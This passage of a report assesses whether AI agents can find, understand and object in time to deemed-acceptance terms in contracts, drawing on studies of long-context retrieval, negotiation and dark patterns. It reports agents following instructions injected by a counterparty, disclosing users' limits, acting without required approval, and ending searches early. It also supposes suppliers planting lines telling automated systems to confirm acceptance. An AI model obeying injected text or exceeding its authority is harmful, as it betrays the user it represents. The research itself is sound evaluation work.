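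When small open models had to look up one stated fact, contradictory near-copies of that fact caused most of the drop in accuracy, and unrelated text caused almost none. Extra length may still make it harder for a model to reason correctly about a fact it has found.

### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length alone in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took problems that models usually solve when short, split each into evidence (such as the facts of an arithmetic problem) and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. In a separate check, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

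With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The model became worse at using information it could still find.

Replacing the filler with blank spaces generally reduced the drop but didn't remove it. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote that x2 equals 100, then that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

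The strictest test used masking, which blocks a model's attention to chosen tokens. The model could use only the evidence and the question, but the masked filler still counted toward the position numbers of the other tokens. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 21.1 points on the multiple-choice problems, 19.6 on arithmetic word problems and 50 on adding three numbers from a list of 50. Mistral 7B, another small model, lost 11.8, 15.1 and 34 points on the same tasks. Du and colleagues concluded that length itself lowers accuracy.

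Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the arithmetic word problems, 1.0 on the multiple-choice problems and none on the addition problems. Gemini 2.0 did better on the word problems with the spaces than without them.

These results apply mainly to the "understand" step of a review. A model that has found the portal sentence and the definition of "Business Day" still has to count forward from Friday 18 December and skip the right holidays. A long agreement could cause the model to miscount even if it quotes both passages perfectly.

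### How other text takes attention from a clause

For the "find" step, the mathematics of attention suggests that content should matter more than length. Because attention weights add up to one, other text that matches the search well takes attention away from the clause. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence as:

a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

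Here s\* is the score for how well the evidence matches the search, and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of everything else. The formula raises e to each score, so a small difference in scores makes a large difference in weight.

In a simplified example with invented scores, each relevant sentence counts as one token, the evidence scores 6, and an ordinary token scores −6. The evidence contributes e⁶, or about 403. An ordinary token contributes about 0.0025, so 30,000 of them contribute about 74, and the evidence gets 403 / (403 + 74), or about 84% of the attention. A near-copy of the evidence that scores 5.5 contributes about 245. Ten near-copies contribute about 2,447, which reduces the evidence's share to about 14%.

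| Text competing with the evidence | Combined contribution | Share left for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tokens at −6 | 74 | 0.84 |
| 80,000 tokens at −6 | 198 | 0.67 |
| 1 near-copy at 5.5 | 245 | 0.62 |
| 10 near-copies at 5.5 | 2,447 | 0.14 |
| 30,000 tokens at −3 | 1,494 | 0.21 |

On these figures, one near-copy takes as much attention as about 99,000 ordinary tokens, more than the whole example agreement contains. But this depends heavily on the filler being irrelevant. In the last row, where each ordinary token scores −3 instead of −6, 30,000 of them do nearly as much harm as ten near-copies. The paragraphs around the portal sentence share much of its vocabulary, so a contract may contain little text that is truly irrelevant.

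### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu tested the prediction on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or sentences in the same form, each giving the code of a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. The text's length and the position of the evidence stayed the same.

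With neutral filler, four of the five models had an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00 at lengths up to about 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, had an accuracy of 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four, stayed at 0.96 or above up to 32,000 tokens.

When the text contained competing sentences, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 0.17 and 0.40.

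Most of the loss came from rival sentences, which gave the river a different code. They appeared by chance because Liu drew the nouns at random. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 with no rivals and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. At about 2,000 tokens, a single rival divided the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B assigned to the right code by about four, averaged on a logarithmic scale, and six or more divided it by about 30. Sentences about other nouns made almost no difference, but Liu couldn't measure their effect separately in texts of 4,096 tokens or more, because every one also contained a rival.

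As Liu describes the test, nothing in the text marks 4821 as the right code and the rival as the wrong one, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. With one rival, that reader would be right about half the time, but at about 32,000 tokens the average text contained 50 rivals. Some of the loss therefore occurs because the question has no single answer, not because the model failed to find the evidence.

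Liu also measured the share of attention that the evidence received. In the eight parts of each model that attended to it most, this share fell from 0.51–0.77 without filler to 0.17–0.31 with competing sentences. The share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. With the invented scores, it would take three near-copies or about 300,000 ordinary tokens to lower the share to that level.

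Liu concedes that lost attention predicts the errors but hasn't been shown to cause them, because no experiment changed the attention directly. All the retrieval results also come from one artificial task and from models far smaller than most customers would use for a contract.

### The dispute over masking

Liu repeated Du and colleagues' masking test on multiple-choice problems and found a similar effect. A 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens, though Liu disputes what the test measures.

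When Liu masked the filler in the secret-code task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points at 32,000 tokens. With the same filler visible, its accuracy did not fall. If length had caused the drop, visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much, since the text was just as long and the filler could also distract the model.

According to Liu, masking creates a gap in the position numbers. The last visible token before the gap might be number 200 and the next 30,201, a pattern that was absent from the model's training. The test may therefore measure how badly a model handles an unfamiliar gap, which never arises when someone pastes a long contract into a prompt.

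This is a strong objection to masking, but Du and colleagues also used unmasked filler. In one version, they put blank spaces before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

Blank spaces may be a poor substitute for ordinary text, however. In Liu's test with multiple-choice problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the same number of masked tokens and 36.0% with blank spaces. Thousands of spaces in a row may be as unfamiliar to a model as a gap in the numbering.

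Liu's objections don't apply to one result, Llama's drop in performance on multiple-choice problems with 30,000 tokens of visible, irrelevant text. Liu tested visible neutral text on such problems only up to 4,096 tokens and accepts that length may hurt reasoning. The two studies are therefore compatible. A small model may still find a clause in a long, dull document but reason about it less reliably.

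### Questions that use different words

Liu's question repeated the evidence almost word for word, which made the lookup easy. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, built a test whose questions share no important words with the evidence. For example, one question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

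GPT-4o answered 99.3% of these questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. It kept most of its short-text accuracy in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but that limit fell to 1,000 tokens when the text included one irrelevant sentence containing a word from the question. The shared word led the model to the wrong sentence.

A customer could easily create the same problem by asking, "Could our prices go up without our signature?" The model may reassure the customer by quoting a harmless clause that fixes prices "until signature of a new price list", because that clause contains two of the question's words and the portal sentence contains none.

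Small open models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on this test fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.7% to 17.2%. On another question-answering task in the same paper, Qwen3-4B's score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same lengths. The low scores at 4,000 tokens show that these models often failed to make the connection even in a short text, so a law firm that uses a small open model has reason to word its questions carefully.

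### Larger models and misleading answers

A model can find the right sentence and still fail Modarressi and colleagues' questions because it doesn't know where the museum is. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72.4% of their question-and-answer pairs need such outside knowledge. Chroma instead wrote eight answers to the same question, some closer to its wording than others, and placed them in texts of different lengths. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

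Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, and it fell faster when the answer's wording was less like the question's. Many of the models could match even the least similar pairs in short texts, so the pairs themselves weren't too difficult. Chroma tried placing the answer at 11 positions in the text and found no notable effect of position in this test.

Chroma then added misleading answers. For one question, about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the true answer was to write every week. One false answer gave similar advice from a college professor, and another gave a classmate's advice that the writer no longer believed in. A single false answer lowered these larger models' accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew as the text got longer.

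The models also failed in different ways. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a contract review, a reply that no answer was found looks like a finding that the agreement contains no deemed-acceptance term. A confident wrong answer might quote the wrong clause, which a lawyer could at least check against the contract.

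Two other results complicate the idea that a clause is harder to find among similar text. Among essays on related subjects, models had more trouble finding an answer about writing than one about computer science, but among computer-science papers the difference was small. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, though Chroma doesn't know why. Contracts are highly organised, so tests that use disconnected filler may overstate how well models review them.

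Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens long. All the models did much better with the extracts. Letting them reason at length before answering improved their results, but they still did better with the extracts. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't there, although they were. Counting the days left to object to a change notice is the same kind of task.

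Chroma works on software that selects relevant text for AI systems, so it benefits commercially if long inputs work badly. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

### Floods spread over many documents

A supplier can also flood a portal over time by posting one change notice among hundreds of delivery reports. An AI agent that searches the portal opens these documents one after another, and what it has read stays in its context window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of accumulation in four large open models, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5. The models had context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and used search tools to answer difficult research questions.

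As the record of a search grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer they admitted they were unsure of, long before the context window was full. On a set of hard web questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its searches this way, and Qwen3.5 ended 53.4%. When the agents searched a fixed collection of documents, which is closer to searching a portal, the rates were 26.0% and 23.6%. Even on questions a model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts, its failed attempts often ended this way.

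Search length and unsuccessful steps both seemed to contribute. Searches with more unsuccessful steps generally ended badly more often than others of similar length, as did longer searches compared with shorter ones that had a similar share of unsuccessful steps. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching lowered its rate on the web questions only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Shortening the record worked much better. When Qwen3.5 replaced its record with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the share of web questions that ended inconclusively fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. But 38.0% of the searches ended without an answer because the agent reached a limit before it finished.

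A portal search should be easier than these questions, which require an agent to combine several obscure clues. A document headed "Change Notice 14" is recognisable as soon as the agent opens it. But an agent that has opened two hundred delivery reports without finding a notice has the kind of record that led the tested agents to stop early. If it then reports that it found no changes, the customer may assume it checked every document.

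### From test texts to contracts

None of these experiments used contracts with deemed-acceptance terms, so applying their results to the supply agreement is an inference. The newest proprietary models tested date from 2025, and the leading models of October 2026 may be much less affected by flooding. Xia and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because such models usually encrypt their reasoning, which the researchers needed to read.

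Contracts contain competing text even when nobody is trying to hide anything. One clause may say that a posted letter is deemed received on the second business day, and another that goods are deemed delivered when the carrier signs for them. These harmless clauses resemble the portal sentence in form but have a different subject, like Liu's sentences about other nouns. If the comparison holds, they should do little to reduce accuracy in a short contract when the customer asks what happens if it doesn't object to a change notice. Their effect in an 80,000-token agreement is unknown.

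A customer who asks for all the "deemed" clauses could make the harmless ones more likely to mislead the model, because that word appears in every one of them but not in the dangerous portal sentence. They would then act much like the decoy sentence that confused GPT-4o. Asking for any term that gives legal effect to silence or a failure to object describes the portal sentence better and excludes most of the others.

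Amendments are more like the rival codes, which did the most harm in Liu's test. Suppose the original schedule gives the customer five business days to object, a first amendment extends this to ten, and a second restores the five days for price changes only. A search for the deadline can now turn up three different passages. Unlike the secret-code task, the contract may include a rule for which one applies, such as a clause giving priority to the latest amendment. But the model has to find all three passages and the priority clause, then apply them in the right order.

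If the model returns only the first amendment, the customer might object to a price rise on the eighth business day, three days too late. Someone checking the model's answer would find the sentence giving ten days in the contract exactly as quoted, and nothing beside it would show that a later document had replaced it.

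## Do AI agents catch unfavourable terms and object before the deadline?

An agent that has found the right clause and the right amendment still has to send an objection in time. No published test seems to have given an AI agent a change notice and a few days to refuse it. The closest evidence comes from agents that negotiate against a clock, bargain for a user, or shop on websites that add extras to the order. Many of these agents ran out of time when nothing reminded them of the clock, and many paid for extras they could simply have removed.

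### Negotiating against a clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether language models adapt as a deadline approaches. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate bargaining over terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Each had a private table showing what every option was worth to it. The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree, with no clock to consult. The software deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech.

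In one condition, the software gave the agents the total time once, at the start. In the other, it also put the remaining time before every message, for example "137 seconds left". GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the updates and in 97 of 300 (32%) with them.

The model could reach a deal when the limit was a number of messages instead of seconds. It closed 98% to 100% of those negotiations, even with only five messages. In the timed negotiations without updates, the agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough turns. Their first offers were worth almost the same with and without updates. The main difference was that they accepted 0.6% of offers without updates and 4.5% with them.

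A missing clock is only part of the explanation. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", which contain no information about the time left, the model closed more deals than with the countdown. Repeating the original time limit at every turn helped much less. The researchers also told three models to estimate the remaining time themselves before each move, with mixed results:

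| Model | Told the limit once | Shown the time left | Told to estimate the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

An instruction to keep track of the deadline may therefore help one model and harm another. GPT-5-mini did badly with this instruction even when the software stopped deducting time for speech. With a 240-second limit, it closed 21% of deals when it had to estimate the time and 98% when it didn't have to.

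The main experiment covered ten model configurations. The countdown raised the deal rate in nine, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so their results show little about how they handle time. Long reasoning could also use up the available time. Qwen3-8B closed about 31% of deals with reasoning turned off and at most 3% with it on.

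These rates can't be applied directly to a response window of several days. An agent that handles portal notices can usually look up the date, and an objection needs only one party to act, while a deal needs two. Nobody gave people the same task, so there is no human rate for comparison. But the experiment does show that a deadline stated once, early in the text, as in the portal sentence, may have little effect on what a model does later. Missing the portal deadline also binds the customer to a deal, whereas the agents that ran out of time in the experiment ended up without one.

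Sehgal and colleagues also describe two 2025 studies. Wang and others found that models gave shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry, though the effect depended on the model and the difficulty of the task. Cheng and others found that agents failed to recognise when their stored information was out of date. An agent that checked the portal on Monday and noted "no new notices" could make the same mistake on Friday by relying on that note instead of checking again.

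### An agent that runs only when called

A language model produces output only when software sends it an input. Many AI agents start when a user makes a request and stop when they have completed it. Such an agent could read the supply agreement in September, explain the portal sentence correctly, and still miss a notice in December because nobody ran it then.

Suppose the customer runs its agent on the first Monday of each month. The supplier posts the notice of 18 December 2026, and the window for objecting closes on 29 December at the latest. The agent next runs on 4 January 2027 and correctly reports that the customer is six days late.

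A simple formula shows how often the agent has to run. Let w be the length of the window, h the time the customer needs to decide and send an objection, and k the interval between runs, all in business days. If notices arrive at random times, then:

P(a run comes early enough) = (w − h) / k, or 1 if that is smaller

If the window to object is five days and deciding takes two, a daily run is always early enough. A weekly run is early enough 60% of the time, and a monthly run (about every 21 business days) 14% of the time. Under Postbank's two-month clause, a monthly run would always have been early enough.

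A new run of the agent may also start with an empty context window, and then the agent can apply the five-day rule only if the software supplies the agreement or the agent's notes from September. Without them, it may file "Change Notice 14" as a routine document. A calendar entry or a standing objection might partly solve this problem, but someone has to arrange it before the notice arrives.

### Bargaining on a user's behalf

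An agent that runs in time must also act in the customer's interest. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests how well models do this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent bargains for a user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. The user sets a limit the agent must never go beyond, a range of offers it must ask about first, and sometimes facts it must not mention. The simulated user and the other side follow fixed rules. Each of 17 open models played 1,435 scenarios.

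To succeed, an agent had to reach the right outcome without breaking the user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A rule-based program succeeded in 92%, but it had an advantage because its author used knowledge of how the scenarios were generated.

Reaching an agreement was weak evidence that the agent had served its user well. The models reached 13,755 agreements and breached at least one of these duties in 48% of them. The share ranged from 18% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the most successful model, to 96% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small one.

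Many of the breaches behind the 48% were disclosures, so the figure does not mean that half the agreements had unacceptable prices. Depending on the model, the agent told the other side its user's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and acted without getting the approval it needed from the user in 2% to 23%. Agreements worse than the user's limit were rarer, at 6% or less for 15 of the 17 models and 26% for the worst.

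In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. A customer that first lets its agent accept price rises of up to 5%, then lowers the figure to 2%, therefore can't assume that the agent will apply the new limit to a change notice. When a company claimed that its offer was final and that no appeal was possible, the agents escalated the complaint in only 56% of cases, although they always could have done so. An agent might also drop an objection to a change notice when an account manager replies that the change is final.

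The other side's messages sometimes contained instructions aimed at the agent, such as a false "compliance check" asking for a passport number. Models followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the scenarios where they received them. A supplier could similarly include a line in its change notices telling automated systems to confirm acceptance. False urgency had no significant effect on faithful success.

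Caution is safer in the benchmark than it would be under the portal sentence, because the simulated user answers questions immediately and an agent that does nothing commits the user to nothing. Under the portal sentence, if an agent asks whether to refuse a price rise and waits six business days for an answer, the customer is deemed to have accepted the rise. Liu also tried a safeguard on one model, using code to check binding steps before the agent could take them. This removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it could not have stopped deemed acceptance, which involves no step for the code to block.

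Liu did not test any leading proprietary models and ran the open models with little or no extended reasoning, so the best current agents may represent their users more faithfully than those Liu tested.

### Contracts that leave one side worse off

Newer models also accept bad contracts, mainly when the outcome is uncertain. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts. One model acted as the customer and another, or a copy of the same model, as the supplier, with up to 50 rounds of proposals. The researchers then calculated what each side could expect to gain if both kept to the contract, allowing for changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries.

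The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. In 24 of those contracts (15.1%), at least one side could expect to do worse than if it had walked away. In the four settings with no or low uncertainty, all nine pairings of models reached mutually beneficial contracts on average. Only three pairings did so in one of the two highly uncertain settings, and seven in the other.

The cost of a term about future change notices is uncertain because it depends on what the supplier later decides to change. An agent negotiating the supply agreement has to put a value on that risk before signature. The models in the study also left out clauses for foreseeable problems, such as a short delivery, unless the prompt encouraged them to include such clauses. Without that encouragement, an agent may not ask for a longer response window or a limit on what a change notice can alter.

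The models were better at responding to open breaches. When the supplier failed to perform, the models playing the customer stopped complying in return in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. They could tell something was wrong from the missing delivery, but a customer with the example agreement may get no such signal until the higher price appears on an invoice, after the deadline to object has passed.

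### Pre-ticked boxes and hidden costs

A pre-ticked box on a shopping website works much like a deemed-acceptance term. If the page adds insurance to an order, the shopper buys it unless they remove it before paying. The box should be easier to catch than the portal sentence because it is on the screen when the shopper has to decide.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserted manipulative designs into 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared agents with 200 people, partly on websites built for the study. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of four websites built for the study. The last two studies use "sneaking" for a group of designs that includes hidden fees and items added to the cart without consent. The table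 shows how often each design worked.

| Test | Design | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusBench | Pre-selected option | 55.9% | 63.3% to 86.7% |
| SusBench | Hidden information, such as an extra fee | 82.4% | 85.3% to 91.7% |
| DECEPTICON | Sneaking | 54.5% | 50.0% to 86.2% |
| TrickyArena | Sneaking | Not tested | 0% to 74.1% |

Agents were not reliably better than people at avoiding these designs, and most had higher failure rates. SusBench had only about 35 tasks per design, and none of the differences between people and agents on a single design was statistically significant. Some failures may have come from the instructions. The instructions for one sample task, a pizza order, were to keep all other options at their defaults. If the page had a pre-ticked extra, leaving it in the order would have followed those instructions.

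As a stronger check, Cuvin and colleagues built versions of their own websites without the manipulative designs. No agent ended up with the unwanted result on those versions, so the designs caused the failures. When a page added an item to the cart, such as a donation, an agent could complete the order without noticing or removing it. In some cases, the agent never mentioned the added item in its reasoning.

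VisualWebArena, the agent with a 0% rate in TrickyArena, completed only 30.8% of tasks even on sites with no manipulative design, so its 0% rate is not evidence that it can spot hidden charges. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed recordings in which weak agents had failed a task but avoided the trick, and found that most had got stuck or stopped too early to encounter it. The three agents that completed the most tasks fell for sneaking 48% to 74% of the time.

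Deemed acceptance removes this accidental protection. If an agent gets stuck on the portal's login page, it sends no objection, and the customer's silence counts as acceptance of the change. A weak agent is therefore more dangerous here than its shopping-test score suggests.

Telling agents what to avoid helped only partly. In a small test by Ersoy and colleagues with a sneaked-in warranty, a subscription pop-up and an advertisement, agents given specific instructions for avoiding these designs still fell for them 43% of the time. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be lower for current agents.

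### Multiplying the four steps

Suppose an agent's chances of reading, finding, understanding and objecting are 95%, 93%, 90% and 90%, each on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded. The 93% is close to GPT-4.1's result when researchers told it which clause to find, and the other three are guesses. The chance of an objection in time is then:

0.95 × 0.93 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.72

Each step looks fairly reliable, but the customer would still miss more than one objection in four. The next table shows the overall chance of objecting in time when only one step is improved.

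| Step improved | Chance now | Overall, with half the failures removed | Overall, with all failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 95% | 73% | 75% |
| Find | 93% | 74% | 77% |
| Understand | 90% | 76% | 80% |
| Object | 90% | 76% | 80% |

Improving either of the weakest steps, understanding the clause or objecting in time, helps most. A model that never missed a clause would raise the overall chance of success only from 72% to 77%, because the other three steps would still fail as often as before.

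The 90% chance of objecting also assumes that the agent runs often enough. If it runs once a week and the customer needs two of the five days to decide, it will run early enough only 60% of the time. The chance of objecting then falls to 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, and the overall chance to about 43%. Running the same agent every day would bring the overall chance back to 72%, while perfect clause-finding on the weekly schedule would raise it only to 46%.

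Multiplying the figures gives an exact result only if each one is the success rate among contracts that passed the earlier steps. Published tests usually measure one step at a time, on different documents, and the steps may not be independent. A long, badly drafted agreement can make a clause harder to find and to understand, so an agent may fail at both steps on the same contracts.

If the four figures were instead separate averages over the same contracts, the overall chance could be anywhere from 68% to 90%. It would be 68% if no contract failed at more than one step, because the failure rates of 5%, 7%, 10% and 10% would add up to 32%. It would be 90% if the failures overlapped as much as possible, because they would all fall in the same 10% of contracts.

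An error on one notice can also carry over to later ones. An agent that misreads the five-business-day window as ten and saves that figure in its notes may use it for every later notice. Any objection it sent after the fifth business day would then be too late, even if its own records showed it as on time.

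## Do human readers do better?

Most ordinary users don't read the terms at all, so an AI reviewer that misses one deemed-acceptance term in ten would still catch more than they do. Lawyers do read contracts, and they have done better than AI tools on some tasks and worse on others. But companies with a commercial interest in such tools ran most of those comparisons, and none of the comparisons tested deemed acceptance.

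### Shoppers who could have opened the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used records of every web page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007. They followed 45,091 households on the sites of 66 software companies, where shoppers could open the licence before buying but didn't have to.

The households made 120,545 visits to the companies that charged for software and opened a licence in 55 of them, or about one visit in 2,200. Even among people who started to pay, at most 0.17% opened it. Those who did spent an average of 47.7 seconds on it, enough to read about a tenth of a licence of average length (2,277 words), which takes 8 to 10 minutes to read in full. If two shoppers in 1,000 open the licence and each reads a tenth, only about one shopper in 5,000 reads any particular sentence.

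In the final version of their study, which covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, Bakos and colleagues again found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence. The NET Institute, a non-profit research body, gave a grant for the first version.

Some economists argue that most buyers don't need to read standard terms, because sellers can't afford to lose the few who do. Bakos and colleagues tested this by estimating the cost of one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. They found that a seller would do better to leave it out, even if it lost every shopper who read the licence. So a supplier has little reason to fear losing careful readers over a deemed-acceptance term in its standard form.

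### Absurd clauses that people accepted

Showing people the terms doesn't help much. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, an invented social network. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They all saw the terms of service, which allowed data sharing with the US National Security Agency and employers and required users to give up their first-born child as payment.

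The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that take 15 to 17 minutes to read. Ninety-three per cent agreed to them, and 98% missed the planted clauses. About 38 students must have declined the terms, but only about 11 noticed the clauses, so most of those who declined had some other reason.

Students signing up for a network in a study had little at stake, but the same researchers later got a similar result with older adults. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 83% of 500 people aged 50 and over accepted terms under which they could lose a kidney. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, it also took four months for anyone to claim $1,000 from the software company PC Pitstop, whose licence offered a possible payment to users who read the section containing the offer and got in touch.

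Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read terms, both when they joined a service and when its terms changed. A customer that receives hundreds of portal notices may likewise be less likely to read one that changes its terms.

For a customer who would never have opened the supply agreement, even a model that misses 12% of clauses when told which kind to look for is a large improvement. The customer still has to give the model the document and ask whether any term treats silence as acceptance.

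### Lawyers with a checklist

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed comparison of recall. All five authors worked for Onit, a legal software company. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and six models reviewed ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. They had a checklist of the client's standards, so this was a search for named issues. For each standard, they had to decide whether the contract met it and find the passages that determined the answer.

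| Reviewer | Recall, deciding | Precision, deciding | Recall, locating | Minutes per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 84.5% | 87.6% | 54.2% | 56 |
| Outsourced reviewers | 82.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 201 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 91.0% | 83.5% | 57.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4-32k | 72.3% | 95.8% | 66.0% | 2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 91.7% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 2 |

Neither people nor models were clearly better. Five of the six models had higher recall than precision when deciding whether an issue was present, while both groups of people had higher precision than recall. The models raised more false alarms, and the people missed more issues. Everyone did worse at locating the relevant passages, and even the outsourced reviewers missed a third of them. A reviewer who correctly decides that the contract is risky but can't locate the portal sentence can't tell the customer about the five-day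 window.

The correct answers were the majority view of a group of senior lawyers, who often disagreed. They scored 0.72 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect. This was the lowest score of the three groups of people, so some answers marked wrong may have matched a minority view among the senior lawyers. The outsourced reviewers scored exactly 1, which is surprising for people working separately. If they worked as a team, their result is closer to that of a single reviewer.

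The time looks realistic for short contracts. Each contract had to fit into GPT-3.5's context window of 16,385 tokens along with the instructions and checklist, so none was longer than about a fifth of the example agreement. At the reading speeds Bakos and colleagues used, reading the example's 60,000 words once would take 3 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours, not counting time to think or check definitions.

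Onit has also compared models with people on invoices, where silence can also count as acceptance. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested models against people who review legal bills. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a later paper from the same team, states that the models did better on the decision and classification tasks. Those tasks concern what is wrong with a bill, not how long the customer has to dispute it.

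### Lawyers who didn't know about the test

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) has a more realistic lawyer baseline. A legal services company recruited independent lawyers, who received the questions as ordinary client work and didn't know they would be compared with AI. They had two weeks to answer and averaged about 39 minutes per question. Law firms wrote the questions and reference answers. A language model marked the responses, and those that failed got a second review.

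Commercial interests are a reason for caution. At least one of the tested vendors was a Vals AI customer, and vendors could withdraw from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from every task in the report. The published scores therefore exclude some results that a vendor may not have liked.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Weakest AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
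| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% | 72.7% |
| Summarizing a document | 50.3% | 77.2% | 58.9% |
| Redlining (proposing or reviewing contract changes) | 79.7% | 59.4% or 65.0% | 53.6% |

The report gives two different scores for Harvey Assistant, the best tool at redlining: 59.4% and 65.0%. The lower score is probably right, because the task had 69 separate marks. Getting 41 of them gives 59.4%, and no whole number of marks gives 65.0%.

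Extraction is the task most like finding a clause, and the four-point gap there between the lawyers and the best tool could be due to chance. The published margin of error for each score is about 3.2 points, which matches one standard error for 204 marks. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap. In question answering, the gap is almost 25 points, more than four times its standard error.

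Some of that larger gap reflects how the lawyers wrote their answers, not what they found. One question asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could, but didn't mention that the party in breach sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the AI tools mentioned this. The lawyers may have seen the provision and thought it didn't need mentioning.

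On other questions, the tools missed text the customer would need. When a contract contained three disclaimers of warranties, every tool found at least one, but none found all three. Another question asked for "most favored nation" clauses, which promise a customer treatment at least as good as anyone else's. The contract had one that didn't use that name. The lawyers and one tool, CoCounsel, found it, while Harvey Assistant quoted irrelevant text and the other tools found nothing. The portal sentence is similar because it never uses the words "silence" or "deemed".

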